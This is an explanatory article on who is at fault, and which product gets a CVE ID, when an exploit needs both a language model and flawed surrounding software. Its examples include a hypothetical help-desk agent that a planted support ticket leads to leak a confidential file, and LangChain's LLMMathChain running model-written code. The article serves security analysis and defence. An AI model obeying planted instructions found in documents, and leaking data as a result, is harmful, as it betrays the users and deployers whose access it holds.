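# Assigning fault when a vulnerability spans a language model and its surrounding software

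## When an exploit needs both a language model and a software bug, what are the parts?

A language model is a trained network that turns input text into output text. By itself, it cannot open a file, send a message or query a database. Companies build products by adding ordinary software that supplies the input, reads the output and acts on it. This surrounding software is everything in the product except the model: the application, the agent framework, the tools, the permissions and the user interface.

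Some attacks on products built around a language model work only because both the model and the surrounding software fail. The model follows an attacker's instructions, and the software then carries out an action that it should have blocked. The model and the software components often come from different suppliers, so somebody has to decide which part was defective. That decision affects which product appears in public vulnerability databases, who writes the fix and, sometimes, who pays for the damage.

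### How an agent works

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Build and Execute Computational Workflows* (2023) explains that ChatGPT and similar models cannot execute code directly. Developers work around this with tools, which are functions that the software lets the model call, for example to read a file or send a message. An agent is a language model together with software that runs it in a loop and carries out its tool calls.

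*LLMMathChain*, a documentation page for LangChain, an open-source framework for building programs with language models, gives a harmless example. A user asks for 551368 divided by 82. The software assembles a prompt from the question and a description of the one available tool, a calculator. The model replies with a short structured request that names the tool and the expression to evaluate. The software reads that request, runs the calculator, gets 6724.0 and adds the result to the conversation. It then calls the model again, which writes a sentence for the user. An agent with a harder task may repeat this loop many times, with much more powerful tools.

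The request for the calculator is only text until a program acts on it, so every program between the model and the action can block it. Protecting the model itself is harder, because it receives text from several sources as one continuous prompt. The deployer (the organisation that puts the product into use and sets its permissions) writes some of the prompt, the user writes some, and the rest may come from web pages, documents or earlier tool results. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*, a 2023 account by the company's team of in-house attackers, describes this as a failure to separate control from data, because the prompt holds both the instructions and the material to work on, and nothing reliably marks which is which.

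### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and the vocabulary of flaws

In prompt injection, an attacker exploits that missing boundary by supplying text that the model treats as instructions. The attacker may type the text into the application (direct injection) or leave it somewhere the application will later read it, such as a document or web page (indirect injection). The harm depends largely on which tools the model can use. In NVIDIA's introductory example, a shoe retailer's chatbot ends up calling its customer a silly name, which does little harm. If the same chatbot could issue refunds, the retailer could lose money.

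A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or told it to refuse. People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and some published definitions are loose enough to allow it. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) summarises the definition of prompt injection from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, as inputs that manipulate a model's behaviour or outputs "beyond intended controls". That description also fits jailbreaks.

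Jailbreaks and prompt injections are easier to tell apart by whose rule the attacker breaks and who gets hurt. In a jailbreak, the user breaks the model developer's rule about what the model may produce. The user gets what he wanted, and any victim is usually someone outside the conversation. In a prompt injection, the attacker breaks a rule about who may direct the product or what they may direct it to do, and the victim is the user or deployer whose access the attacker uses. Who typed the text is a poor guide, because a hostile customer may type an injection into the chat window himself. If that lets him run programs on the deployer's server, he has broken the deployer's rule, whether or not the model's developer objects to the content.

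In security, a weakness is a type of flaw, such as a missing check on file paths. A vulnerability is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a particular product. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), somebody must be able to exploit it to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The CVE Program is the international scheme that gives publicly known vulnerabilities their identifiers, called CVE IDs. An exploit is the input or procedure that turns a vulnerability into actual harm. A combined exploit needs both a model's susceptibility and a defect or missing check in the surrounding software.

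### The help-desk assistant

Suppose a company runs a help-desk assistant. It buys access to a language model from one supplier, runs the assistant on an open-source agent framework, and adds a third-party file tool so the assistant can look things up in a folder of manuals. The company intends the assistant to read only that folder.

An outsider submits a support ticket containing planted instructions. An employee asks the assistant to deal with the ticket. The model treats the planted text as instructions and produces a request for a file outside the permitted folder. The framework passes the request to the tool, which opens the file without checking its location. The assistant's reply to the ticket then sends the file's confidential contents to the outsider.

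The missing check is an ordinary mistake. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) reports a real parallel in Langroid, another open-source agent framework (CVE-2026-50181). Langroid's file tools could read and write outside their permitted folder in version 0.63.0, and version 0.64.0 confined them to it. Fault was easier to assign there because the tools were part of the framework, whereas at the invented help desk five parties could each have prevented the leak.

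| Party | Its part in the leak | A change that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Supplied a model that treated a ticket as instructions | A model that ignored this planted text |
| Framework author | Wrote the loop that passed the request to the tool | A confirmation step before the tool opens a file |
| Tool author | Wrote the function that opened the file | A check that the file lies inside the permitted folder |
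| Deployer | Joined the pieces together and set their permissions | An account for the tool that can read only that folder |
| User | Asked the assistant to deal with the ticket | Answering the ticket by hand |

The outsider is the wrongdoer, of course, but he has no product to repair and the company may never learn who he is.

Removing the part in any row would make the exploit fail. This is true even of the employee's part, although the employee used the assistant for exactly what the company installed it to do and had no reason to suspect anything. Because every party meets this test, it cannot settle who was at fault. Deciding that requires a view about what each party owed the others, such as whether the tool's author had promised to confine it to a folder, or whether the model's developer had ever claimed that the model could distinguish a ticket from an instruction.

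The changes in the table also differ in how much they prevent. A path check stops every request for a file outside the permitted folder, including this one, whether it began with an attacker, a careless employee or a model error. LangChain (2023) similarly wrote of its own framework that unsafe output can arise "naturally or maliciously". A model that ignores one planted text may still follow the next. But the path check does not make the model less susceptible to planted text. If the permitted folder holds other customers' records, a second ticket could extract them without breaking any rule that the tool enforces. There is therefore a case for repairing both components. Even if one repair would have stopped this leak, that does not show that the other component was sound.

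Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 published vulnerabilities associated with 230 open-source AI components, and five researchers traced by hand how an attacker would exploit them. Only 41 required the model to play a part in the exploit. Another 75 were in software built around language models, but an attacker could exploit them without involving the model. Just over half of the 41 were rated critical. In 20 of the 41, the software executed code or expressions that the model had written. In seven, including cases like the help desk example, the vulnerability came from the model's choice of tools or of what to pass to them.

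These figures suggest that combined exploits make up a small share of the recorded flaws in AI software. They are weaker evidence of how often models are at fault, because the search matched the names of open-source components against the affected-product fields of vulnerability databases and would probably have missed a flaw in a hosted model alone. The classification also depends on how an attacker reaches the code. If outsiders could send file requests directly to the help desk's tool, the same missing check would move into the group of 75, even with the tool's code unchanged.

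### Four questions that people run together

"Whose fault was it?" can mean at least four things, and the help desk gives each of them a different answer.

The leak had five causes: the planted text, the model's response to it, the framework's lack of a warning, the missing check and the overly broad permissions.

Another question is which product gets the identifier. A CVE record has to list at least one affected product so that the people who run it can find out and update. The file tool is the obvious candidate, though the CVE Program's rules decide such cases. Listing the tool does not imply that its author behaved worse than anyone else.

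Who can most easily fix the vulnerability is a practical question, and the answer depends on how much time is available. The tool's author can probably add the check in a few lines and protect every company that installs the update. The deployer can protect only itself, but it can restrict the tool's account immediately, without waiting for anyone else. Retraining the model would take far more effort than either, and the developer could not guarantee that it had worked.

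Who must pay depends on contracts, the law and what each party knew or said. The customers whose data leaked dealt with the company that ran the help desk and may never have heard of the tool's author. That company could have to compensate them for a mistake in the tool's code, and then have trouble recovering the money from the author, a volunteer who gave the code away.

Arguments about combined exploits go wrong when people use the answer to one of these questions to answer another. For example, a model developer may mistakenly treat the tool's CVE record as proof that the model was not involved, or a tool author may mistakenly treat the claim that the model "caused" the leak as proof that the tool needs no repair.

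### An early real case: CVE-2023-29374

LLMMathChain, a LangChain component, had a model turn a maths question into Python code and then ran the code. This allowed anyone who could ask it a question to run their own code on the host machine.

A third party reported the problem publicly on LangChain's GitHub page on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed in February. By NVIDIA's account, its team found the flaw independently and requested a CVE ID at the end of March because the issue was severe and LangChain had not promptly mitigated it. MITRE, the American non-profit that acts as the CVE Program's secretariat, assigned the identifier, and the program published the record, *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), on 5 April.

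The CVE record for CVE-2023-29374 has a one-sentence description that lists LangChain "through 0.0.131" as affected and describes the attack as prompt injection. Its supplier, product and version fields contain only "n/a". OSV's *GHSA-fprp-p869-w6q2* (2023), a copy of GitHub's advisory, lists the package langchain in every version up to 0.0.131. *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, gives the same product and last version. None of the three records names a language model.

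NVIDIA ran its demonstration on OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and expected that other models would need only slight changes to the wording. This partly explains why the record names the framework, since switching models would not have removed the problem. Yet NVIDIA also wrote that "the core issue is a prompt injection vulnerability", which puts the cause largely in how models read text. In the same article, NVIDIA advised developers to treat all model output as potentially malicious and to restrict what the software does with it. This remedy applies to the software rather than the model, but that does not contradict NVIDIA's account of the cause.

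The repair took more than one attempt. Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier*, which includes findings from the security firm Include Security, describes an early proposed patch as almost as bad as the original problem. Other developers pointed out that the patch was incomplete. NVIDIA lists the exploit it found as fixed as of version 0.0.141. LangChain's developers stopped passing the model's text to Python's general interpreter and used numexpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions, instead.

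In September 2023 LangChain received a second identifier, CVE-2023-39631, because the evaluation function in numexpr, another supplier's library that LLMMathChain used, could also run arbitrary code. GitHub's advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *ghsa-f73w-4m7g-ch9x* (2023), lists both packages as affected, with fixes in LangChain 0.0.308 and numexpr 2.8.5. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) files the flaw under numexpr, though its headline calls LangChain vulnerable. LangChain has since deprecated LLMMathChain. The replacement code in its documentation still uses numexpr but limits what an expression can reach. None of these software repairs required a change to a model.

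LangChain dealt with some related components differently. In July 2023 it announced that it had moved everything that had "raised CVEs" into a separate package for experimental code. Consumer Reports later tested one of these components, which ran model-written code to answer questions about product ratings. The public vulnerability entry recommended upgrading to version 0.0.325 or higher, but Include Security found that the developers had moved the dangerous code without repairing it, and the exploit still worked. Consumer Reports, as the deployer, could not count on a fix from upstream. It reconsidered whether it needed a Python interpreter and began to experiment with alternatives.

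## How do the CVE rules decide which product is vulnerable?

The public records for LLMMathChain name LangChain but no language model. Anyone who writes such a record today has to follow the CNA Operational Rules. A CNA (CVE Numbering Authority) is an organisation, often the product's supplier, that the CVE Program has authorised to assign CVE IDs within a stated scope. Version 4.2.0 of the rules took effect on 25 August 2026. The program does not apply rule changes to older records, so this version would govern a new report about the help-desk assistant but not what CNAs did in 2023.

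The CVE rules have no section on language models, so a CNA has to use the general rules to decide which product is vulnerable. In those rules, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a CNA can depart from without breaking the rules, and MAY marks a free choice.

### What makes a flaw a vulnerability

The CVE definition of a vulnerability has two parts. The first, given earlier, covers damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second covers conditions or behaviours that let somebody violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", meaning a rule about who may do what. A policy is explicit if the supplier has written it down, and implicit if users could reasonably take it for granted.

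Suppose the help desk's file tool has a setting where the deployer names the permitted folder. That setting amounts to an explicit security policy. The tool violated that policy and a confidential file left the company, so the tool has a vulnerability under both parts of the definition.

The answer changes if the tool's documentation says that the tool opens any file it is asked for and that the calling program must do the restricting. The same code now does what its author said it would do, and the broken policy belongs to whoever connected the tool to a model that reads outsiders' tickets. A CNA could not tell these two situations apart by reading the code. The CVE Program has similarly advised participants in a 2026 pilot that brings in AI researchers as CNAs not to assign an ID if untrusted input can reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has no real security relevance.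 What a supplier says about supported uses can therefore decide the case.

The model is harder to judge. If its developer has stated that the model puts the deployer's instructions above anything in a document, a reporter can point to that statement. Otherwise the reporter has to argue that the policy is implicit, and the developer can reply that nobody familiar with language models would assume it. Rule 4.1.13 also allows CNAs to recognise new vulnerabilities when attitudes shift, as they did about protocols that send data unencrypted. By the same reasoning, a framework that carries out a model's requests unchecked could be considered vulnerable now even if it wouldn't have been in 2022.

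Under rule 4.1.1, if a supplier says that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree. There is no matching rule that they should accept a supplier's denial.

Rule 4.1.2 excludes conditions and behaviours that have no security impact, such as giving an attacker extra access or making the target less available. This excludes many complaints about models. For example, if planted text makes a chatbot with no tools answer in rhyme, nobody gains access to anything. At the help desk, however, the model followed instructions and this led to a leak. Following them would have been harmless without the tool, and the missing path check was harmless until something requested the wrong file. The rule therefore gives no reason to blame one component rather than the other.

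### Filters, default settings and permissions

Many products put a filter in front of the model to catch planted instructions. Under Rule 4.1.6, CNAs should not normally count the bypass of such a filter, or of any other "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique, as a vulnerability. The rule makes exceptions when the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw.

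The help desk's filter would get no CVE ID if the outsider's ticket got past it because of the ticket's wording, but it could get one if it crashed on long tickets and then let everything through. The rule exempts only the filter, so the tool's missing path check is a vulnerability in both cases, and the tool's author cannot excuse it by saying that the filter should have stopped the ticket.

It is less clear whether rule 4.1.6 also covers a model's training. Developers train models to resist planted instructions, and this training works much like an imperfect filter. If it is treated as one, each successful prompt injection is another bypass and would not get a CVE identifier. Someone who disagrees could invoke the exception for "fundamentally ineffective" techniques, but the rules do not specify how often a defence must fail to count as one.

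The framework contributed to the leak by passing on the file request without asking anyone to confirm it. If this was the default setting, it falls under rule 4.1.3, for which the August 2026 revision expanded the guidance. CNAs should treat a default as a vulnerability if it enables direct exploitation or produces surprising security behaviour that the supplier has documented poorly. They may decline to do so if the default is consistently documented and widely known. A supplier has a good defence if it states on the first page of its manual that tools run without confirmation, but not if it implies in the manual that a person approves each action.

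The company that deployed the assistant gave the tool's account access to too many files. CNAs should not treat well-documented changes that an authorised user makes to a product's default settings as vulnerabilities, and they should not assign IDs for products that were never publicly available. Under these rules, the company would probably be left out of the CVE record, because it set the access itself and assembled the assistant for its own staff. Its customers may still reasonably hold it responsible for the leak.

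A CNA must still do this analysis when the product contains AI, because Rule 4.2.3 forbids CNAs to decide whether to assign an ID solely by the type of technology. The rule's examples include artificial intelligence and machine learning. A policy of not assigning IDs to models is therefore not a sufficient reason to refuse one, though the fact that an output gave nobody any access could be.

### One vulnerability or two

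Suppose the CNA accepts that the missing path check is a vulnerability and is considering whether the model's response to the ticket is another. Its main test is whether the two are independently fixable, meaning that a supplier could fix one without fixing the other. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting* (2016) proposed this test to replace counting by type of vulnerability. According to the program's *CVE Counting Rules*, an older official guide, two bugs pass if someone could write a code fix for only one of them, even if the supplier fixes both at once.

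The help desk has two problems by this test. The tool's author can add a path check, the model's developer can train the model to ignore such tickets, and neither has to change the other's product. Rule 4.2.11 recommends different IDs for independently fixable vulnerabilities.

Rule 4.1.10, however, recommends that CNAs treat interdependent conditions that cause a vulnerability as one vulnerability. The example in the rules is a buffer overflow that occurs only when an integer overflow occurs. In a typical case, a program calculates how much memory it needs, but the result is too large for the space that holds the number, so a much smaller number is stored instead. The program then reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. The programmer's two mistakes give an attacker only one way to exploit the program. Rule 4.2.15 requires two vulnerabilities to share one ID if they are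 "fully interdependent".

The help desk leak also fits this description, because each part can be repaired separately but neither caused the leak alone. In the overflow example, too, a programmer could fix the problem by either correcting the arithmetic or adding a check before the program writes to memory. So the possibility of separate repairs cannot be enough to justify separate IDs. If the two parts are fully interdependent, the prohibition in 4.2.15 outranks the recommendation in 4.2.11.

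The rules do not define "fully". In the overflow example, the faulty arithmetic matters only because of the memory that the program then reserves. In the help desk leak, the model and the file tool depended on each other, but each could do damage without the other. The model might forward a confidential message to an outsider if it were connected to a tool that sends email. The file tool would leak files, with no model involved, if it were built into a website that passes on file names typed by visitors.

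It makes sense to assess the tool and the model separately, because a CVE record goes to everyone who runs the product, not just the company where someone first noticed the flaw. On this reading, the tool gets a CVE ID for the missing check, and the model gets one only if its behaviour violates its own security policy.

Under rule 4.2.12, a CNA that is still unsure whether two issues can be fixed independently should assign a single ID. In practice, the file tool would be the easier product to list because it has numbered versions and an obvious fix. The record can still describe the model's part, since it may state several causes, and the rules encourage CNAs to explain complicated decisions in the description or references.

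*The CVE program's new rules*, an article by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, calls the definition of "independently fixable" too vague to be useful in practice. This is too harsh for ordinary software. If two functions in the same program each lack a check, a programmer could clearly fix one and leave the other. The criticism is stronger where nobody agrees on what a fix would be, as when a developer retrains a model with no guarantee of success.

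The rules recommend that a CNA assign an ID whether or not a fix exists, but the lack of a reliable fix makes the counting test hard to apply. The CVE Program leaves the interpretation of "independently fixable" to a CNA's judgment, so two careful CNAs could count the help desk's problems differently and both comply.

### When one product relies on another

Rule 4.2.14 comes closest to describing a combined exploit. It applies when one product is vulnerable because it uses the functionality or specification of another. The CNA has to ask whether that functionality or specification can be used securely.

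Suppose a published standard for login messages includes a signature that the receiving program can verify, but some programs skip the verification and attackers forge logins to them. Because the standard can be used securely, the CNA must give each of those programs its own ID, and each program's author has something to fix. If the standard instead had no signature or other way to detect forgeries, every program that followed it would be exposed, however careful its author was, and the CNA would have to assign one ID for the whole problem. If the CNA can't tell whether the standard can be used securely, it should assign a separate ID to each program it knows is vulnerable.

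The same rule can be applied with a language model in place of the login standard. The help desk's software uses the model's ability to request files. There was a secure way to use that ability in the case of the leaked file, because a path check would have blocked the request. Rule 4.2.14 therefore gives the same result as the definition of a vulnerability. The tool that lacked the check gets an ID, and so does any other supplier's tool that lacks it.

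Rule 4.2.13 covers a related situation, in which several products contain the same flaw. Together the two rules give these results for twenty products:

| Situation | CVE IDs |
|---|---|
| All twenty include the same file tool, which lacks a path check | One, shared by all twenty |
| Each has a file tool that its own supplier wrote, and every supplier forgot the check | Twenty |
| All twenty act on requests from one model, and each ignored a secure way of doing so | Twenty |
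| All twenty act on requests from one model, and no secure way of doing so exists | One |
| All twenty act on requests from one model, and the CNA cannot tell whether a secure way exists | Twenty, if the CNA knows that all are vulnerable |

The rules do not specify which product should be assigned the single ID when no secure way exists. The model is the natural candidate because the twenty products share it.

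The outcome depends heavily on how the CNA describes the functionality. Software can securely let a model request manuals from one folder by checking each file path. But suppose the company wants its assistant to read strangers' tickets, consult every customer's records and send replies without supervision. A path check would not help, because all the files the assistant needs are inside the permitted folder. The software would have to keep confidential records out of any conversation that contains a stranger's text, and the company might fairly object that this is no longer the product it wanted. Rule 4.2.14 does not specify how much usefulness a supplier must sacrifice before a secure way of using the product no longer counts as using the functionality. Specialists disagree about whether language models can be used securely for such purposes at all.

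A CNA that takes no side in that disagreement is uncertain, and an uncertain CNA should assign separate IDs to the vulnerable implementations. The rules therefore favour assigning IDs to applications, frameworks and tools, even if nobody has shown that the model is sound. For this reason, finding few CVE records that name a model is not enough to conclude that models are rarely at fault.

The rules' advice for uncertain CNAs depends on what they are unsure about. Rule 4.2.12 recommends one ID when a CNA cannot tell whether two issues are separate. Rule 4.2.14 recommends several when it cannot tell whether several products have misused something or whether the thing itself is unsafe. In the help desk example, a CNA could follow both rules by assigning one ID for the leak, covering the missing check and the model's response, and another for a second supplier's tool that lacks the same check.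 The model would not get its own ID under either rule.

LangChain's second identifier, CVE-2023-39631, shows that rule 4.2.14 can also be awkward to apply to ordinary libraries. GitHub's advisory listed both LangChain and the numexpr library under that one ID. Under today's rules, a CNA would ask whether LangChain could have called numexpr securely. LangChain later restricted its use of the library, which suggests that it could have. If so, a separate ID for LangChain would be appropriate. But GitHub also listed a fixed version of numexpr, which is hard to explain if only LangChain was at fault.

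### Who decides

The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the product's supplier, has a right of first refusal, so the reporter must contact it and let it decide first whether to assign an ID. To find the right CNA, the reporter has to judge which product is vulnerable, which is the question the CNA must answer. A researcher who blames the model will contact its developer, while one who blames the missing check will contact the tool's author or a CNA whose scope includes the tool.

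CNAs write their own scope definitions, which their supervising organisations, called Roots, must approve. A model developer that becomes a CNA for all its products is therefore the first to decide on reports about its models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency has called for AI companies to be more closely integrated into the CVE Program.

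A CNA's right of first refusal is weaker once the flaw is public. If the CNA declines to assign an ID, fails to answer within 72 hours or has announced in advance that it will not assign one, a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root finds one, it must direct another CNA to assign an ID as quickly as possible, and no later than 72 hours after it learned of the refusal.

These deadlines do not apply before the flaw is made public. If the CNA denies that there is a vulnerability, the requester has to open a dispute. If the CNA agrees that there is one but chooses not to assign an ID, the requester can skip the dispute and go to a CNA of last resort, which handles cases that other CNAs do not cover. A requester that is itself a CNA with suitable scope can also assign the ID. A supplier's denial therefore delays an assignment for longer before publication than after it, which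 gives researchers a reason to publish.

The August 2026 revision removed one way of preventing this by requiring each CNA to offer a way to request IDs without terms that restrict the work needed to assign IDs and publish records. A supplier that accepts reports only under such terms effectively gives up its right of first refusal.

Under Rule 4.2.16.6, if the framework's author is a CNA and learns of a vulnerability in an upstream dependency, it must notify the upstream supplier. If that supplier is also a CNA, it gets the first opportunity to assign an ID. A model that the framework calls over the internet is arguably such a dependency, although the rule does not mention models. The model's developer does not have to agree that its model is vulnerable. If it says that the framework should have checked the model's request, the rule does not settle which of them is right.

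The help desk's file tool may well come from a volunteer who is not a CNA, in which case a request can go to MITRE, which acts as a CNA of last resort. MITRE prefers requests from the supplier but accepts them from whoever found the flaw if the supplier is unwilling or cannot be reached. The requester must identify what is affected, categorise the problem and state a good-faith belief that it is valid and new. This gives the requester considerable influence over which product the record names, especially when the supplier is silent. MITRE checks, as far as is practical, that there is reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, and leaves the finder and supplier to handle any coordination between themselves.

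MITRE can also assign an ID within another CNA's scope after someone validly disputes that CNA's refusal to assign one. MITRE says this is common with suppliers that have a "bug bar", meaning they assign IDs only to flaws above a certain level of risk. Once the supplier has declined, the request joins MITRE's queue with all the others and gets no special treatment.

Anyone may dispute a decision that a vulnerability exists, an assignment, or the contents of a record. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a case in which a supplier's CNA and another CNA, acting for a researcher, could not agree on whether there was a vulnerability. The researcher's CNA took the dispute to MITRE, acting as a top-level Root, and MITRE put the two CNAs in contact. The researcher's CNA eventually published the record, so a supplier's refusal does not by itself block publication.

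A CNA can mark a published record as disputed, and must then include an explanation. A tool's author could use this to record their view that the model was to blame. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October, members of the CVE Board, which governs the program, disagreed about records that stay disputed permanently. Some suggested that a group representing several perspectives should make a final decision. Others preferred to keep both sides' views on the record and let readers judge for their own systems. Keeping both views has some appeal for combined exploits, because a deployer who can change only the permissions may learn more from two competing explanations than from a final decision.

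Under rule 4.4.3, a CNA that cannot reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort should "err on the side of assignment". The stated purpose is to let people identify and discuss a "Vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus about such an issue develops, the CVE Program must consider changing its rules. The rule gives a model developer a reason to assign an ID when it cannot tell whether its model's behaviour is a vulnerability, but it has little effect on a developer that is confident the behaviour is not one.

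### How the CVE Board has approached AI

The Board tested the current approach on AI before adopting it. In spring 2024, after a conference in Raleigh, North Carolina, members and other participants sorted examples of supposed AI vulnerabilities and judged them by the draft of what became version 4.0 of the rules. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for 17 April record that they saw no reason why the program could not assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities found in large language models.

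This removed the objection that models are the wrong kind of thing to have CVE IDs, but it did not establish which model behaviours are vulnerabilities. One participant offered to draft a blog post on what was in scope.

By late August the program had published a first post, which it intended as the start of a series. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for 21 August show how much remained unsettled. CNAs of last resort kept receiving the same kinds of question about AI, and an informal working group was collecting cases from which to derive what it called guardrails. The group considered a vulnerability in a particular AI product straightforward. It was unsure about three other matters:

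- whether poor output from an AI product is a vulnerability
- whether it is one to use a product trained for one field, such as medicine, in another, such as business, where it gives poor results
- how to identify the affected version of a service that its supplier changes daily or more often

The general rules partly answer these questions. Poor output does not by itself have a security impact, whether it results from bad training or use in the wrong field. It does have one if, for example, it gives an attacker access to something. A CVE record can identify product versions by date, and CNAs must use a special tag for products that exist only as hosted services. But dates are of limited use if the supplier does not disclose when it changed the model.

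A combined exploit does not fit this list well. In the working group's straightforward case, everyone already knows which product has the vulnerability. But at the help desk, "the AI product" could mean the model, the framework or the tool.

Version 4.0 of the rules was already in force when the CVE Program held a workshop for CNAs in October 2024. The program's *CVE CNA Workshop Session Summaries 2024* (2024) report that Art Manion, a Board member, presented the version's time limits on first refusal, its neutrality between technologies and its open approach to cloud services and AI. He also stressed the importance of judgment. The program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024) confirm that CNAs kept their discretion over what to assign IDs for. The rules thus allowed IDs for AI vulnerabilities without specifying which ones qualified.

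At the CVE Board's meeting on 11 December 2024, a member warned that guardrails were urgently needed. Without clear guidance, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2024), outside organisations might shape the scope of CVE IDs in AI and produce inconsistencies. The Board also discussed Google's decision to follow Microsoft in publishing CVE records for cloud flaws that require no action from customers. This practice is relevant to hosted models too, because a developer that retrains one fixes it for every customer at once.

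The AI working group, which had grown to 30 members, had prepared a survey on what is "CVE-able" in AI. It asked respondents for their general views and for the specific cases in which they would assign a CVE ID. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 22 January call the results "surprisingly mixed". The summary gives no figures, so we can't tell how much respondents disagreed or whether combined exploits were the reason. The disagreement still matters because the respondents had chosen to work on the problem, and the rules rely heavily on the judgment of people like them. The group was also still trying to distinguish terms such as "model" and "system". Without that distinction, two CNAs could describe the same exploit as a flaw in different things.

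A second blog post followed on 18 February 2025. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for the next day record that the group had revised it with help from specialists who maintain CWE, a catalogue of weakness types, and was asking CNAs and others working on AI for comments.

By October 2025 the working group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. According to the CVE Program, the draft was meant to clarify when AI vulnerabilities should receive CVE IDs. It covered prompt injection and deserialization bugs, in which a program loads a saved file, such as a model, and runs code hidden in it. The group stressed that problems mostly "arise in" the products that use AI models, and less often in the models, a position NVIDIA shares.

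This is compatible with the April 2024 conclusion, which the Board did not withdraw, because most issues can arise in applications while some belong to models. The statement also fits rule 4.2.14, under which a CNA assigns IDs to vulnerable implementations both when a secure way exists and when the CNA cannot tell whether one does. But "arise in" is ambiguous. The help desk's leak arose in the application in the sense that files left through the tool, and that would be equally true if the model were the worse of the two components. The Board discussed the need for more precise guidance on the difference between a vulnerability, a weakness and an exploit. It had not settled whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. Members also liked the idea of putting worked examples on the program's website, which might help CNAs more than another general statement.

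The draft did not change the rules. Version 4.2.0, which the program approved ten months later, mentions artificial intelligence only once, in the ban on deciding by technology alone, and its list of revisions includes nothing specific to AI. A CNA that receives the help-desk report today must still apply the general rules on policy, impact, fixability and secure use.

By then the program was dealing with a different AI problem, the flood of vulnerabilities that AI tools were finding in all kinds of software. More than 700 people registered to discuss it at a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July, and some of what they said also applies to combined exploits. Daniel Larson of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, described findings in dependencies and abandoned projects where it was hard to tell who should assign the ID. Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys argued that CVE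 information should show more clearly how vulnerabilities combine into an attack. Users of the help desk's file tool could then learn from its record that a model reading outsiders' text can trigger the flaw, even if nobody had settled whether the model was defective.

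## Is a jailbreak or a prompt injection a bug in the model?

Under the CVE rules, the answer depends largely on whether a language model can be used securely, and security specialists disagree about that. Some think that a model that follows planted instructions is working normally and that the bug is in the software that trusted its output. Others think that a component that can't distinguish an instruction from a document is defective, even if nobody knows how to fix it. Jailbreaks should be considered separately because many of them don't give the attacker access to anything.

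### NVIDIA's argument against IDs for models

The most detailed case for blaming the software is NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. It describes a model as a file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing until a framework loads it and an application puts it to use. The company's AI Red Team sorts the CVE IDs that people propose for models into three categories:

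- flaws in the software that loads or serves the model, such as insecure session handling
- supply chain problems, such as tampered weights or poisoned training data
- statistical behaviour of the model, such as memorising training data, showing bias or responding badly to hostile input

Software flaws are the easy cases. If a saved model file carries hidden code, converting it to a safer format removes the danger without changing the model. The dispute is mostly about statistical behaviour. NVIDIA puts jailbreaks in that category, and by the same reasoning prompt injection belongs there too.

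For any proposed ID, NVIDIA asks whether the model has failed its intended inference function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the issue is unique to that model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it. It answers no to both questions in almost all cases.

The help desk's file tool ran exactly as coded, but it has a vulnerability because its author promised to keep it inside one folder. By that standard, a developer that sells a model for use in agents, and says it will give the deployer's instructions priority over the contents of a document, has described a function that the model can fail to perform. A model intended only for inference, which means running it to get an output, could hardly fail, because every output is whatever the weights compute. But the same reasoning would imply that the file tool has no vulnerability either.

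NVIDIA's advice on leaked training data has a related gap. NVIDIA recommends handling the problem "at the system level", for example with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record has much influence on the result. But developers usually apply differential privacy while training a model, and a deployer who rents the finished model can't change how it was trained.

The evidence is mixed on whether the weakness is unique to particular models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a paper led by the security firm Gray Swan AI, reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model. Some strategies worked across 21 of the 41 behaviours tested and against several families of models. These results support NVIDIA's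 view that susceptibility is a property of the whole class of models. However, the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a deployer's choice of model could change an attacker's chances by a factor of 17.

The model version also matters. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic found no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. A record that listed Opus 4.8 as affected would therefore give deployers a reason to upgrade, but it would not show that they would be safe afterwards. Even if the browser scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and an outsider who can submit unlimited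 tickets needs only one to work.

A vulnerability can receive an ID even if the same attack works on a whole class of products. SQL injection, for example, is a well-known class of attack on programs that use databases, and CNAs give each affected program its own ID. But each of those programs has faulty code that its author can correct, and the record can list the version that contains the correction. NVIDIA's stronger argument is that a record for a model would give users little they could act on.

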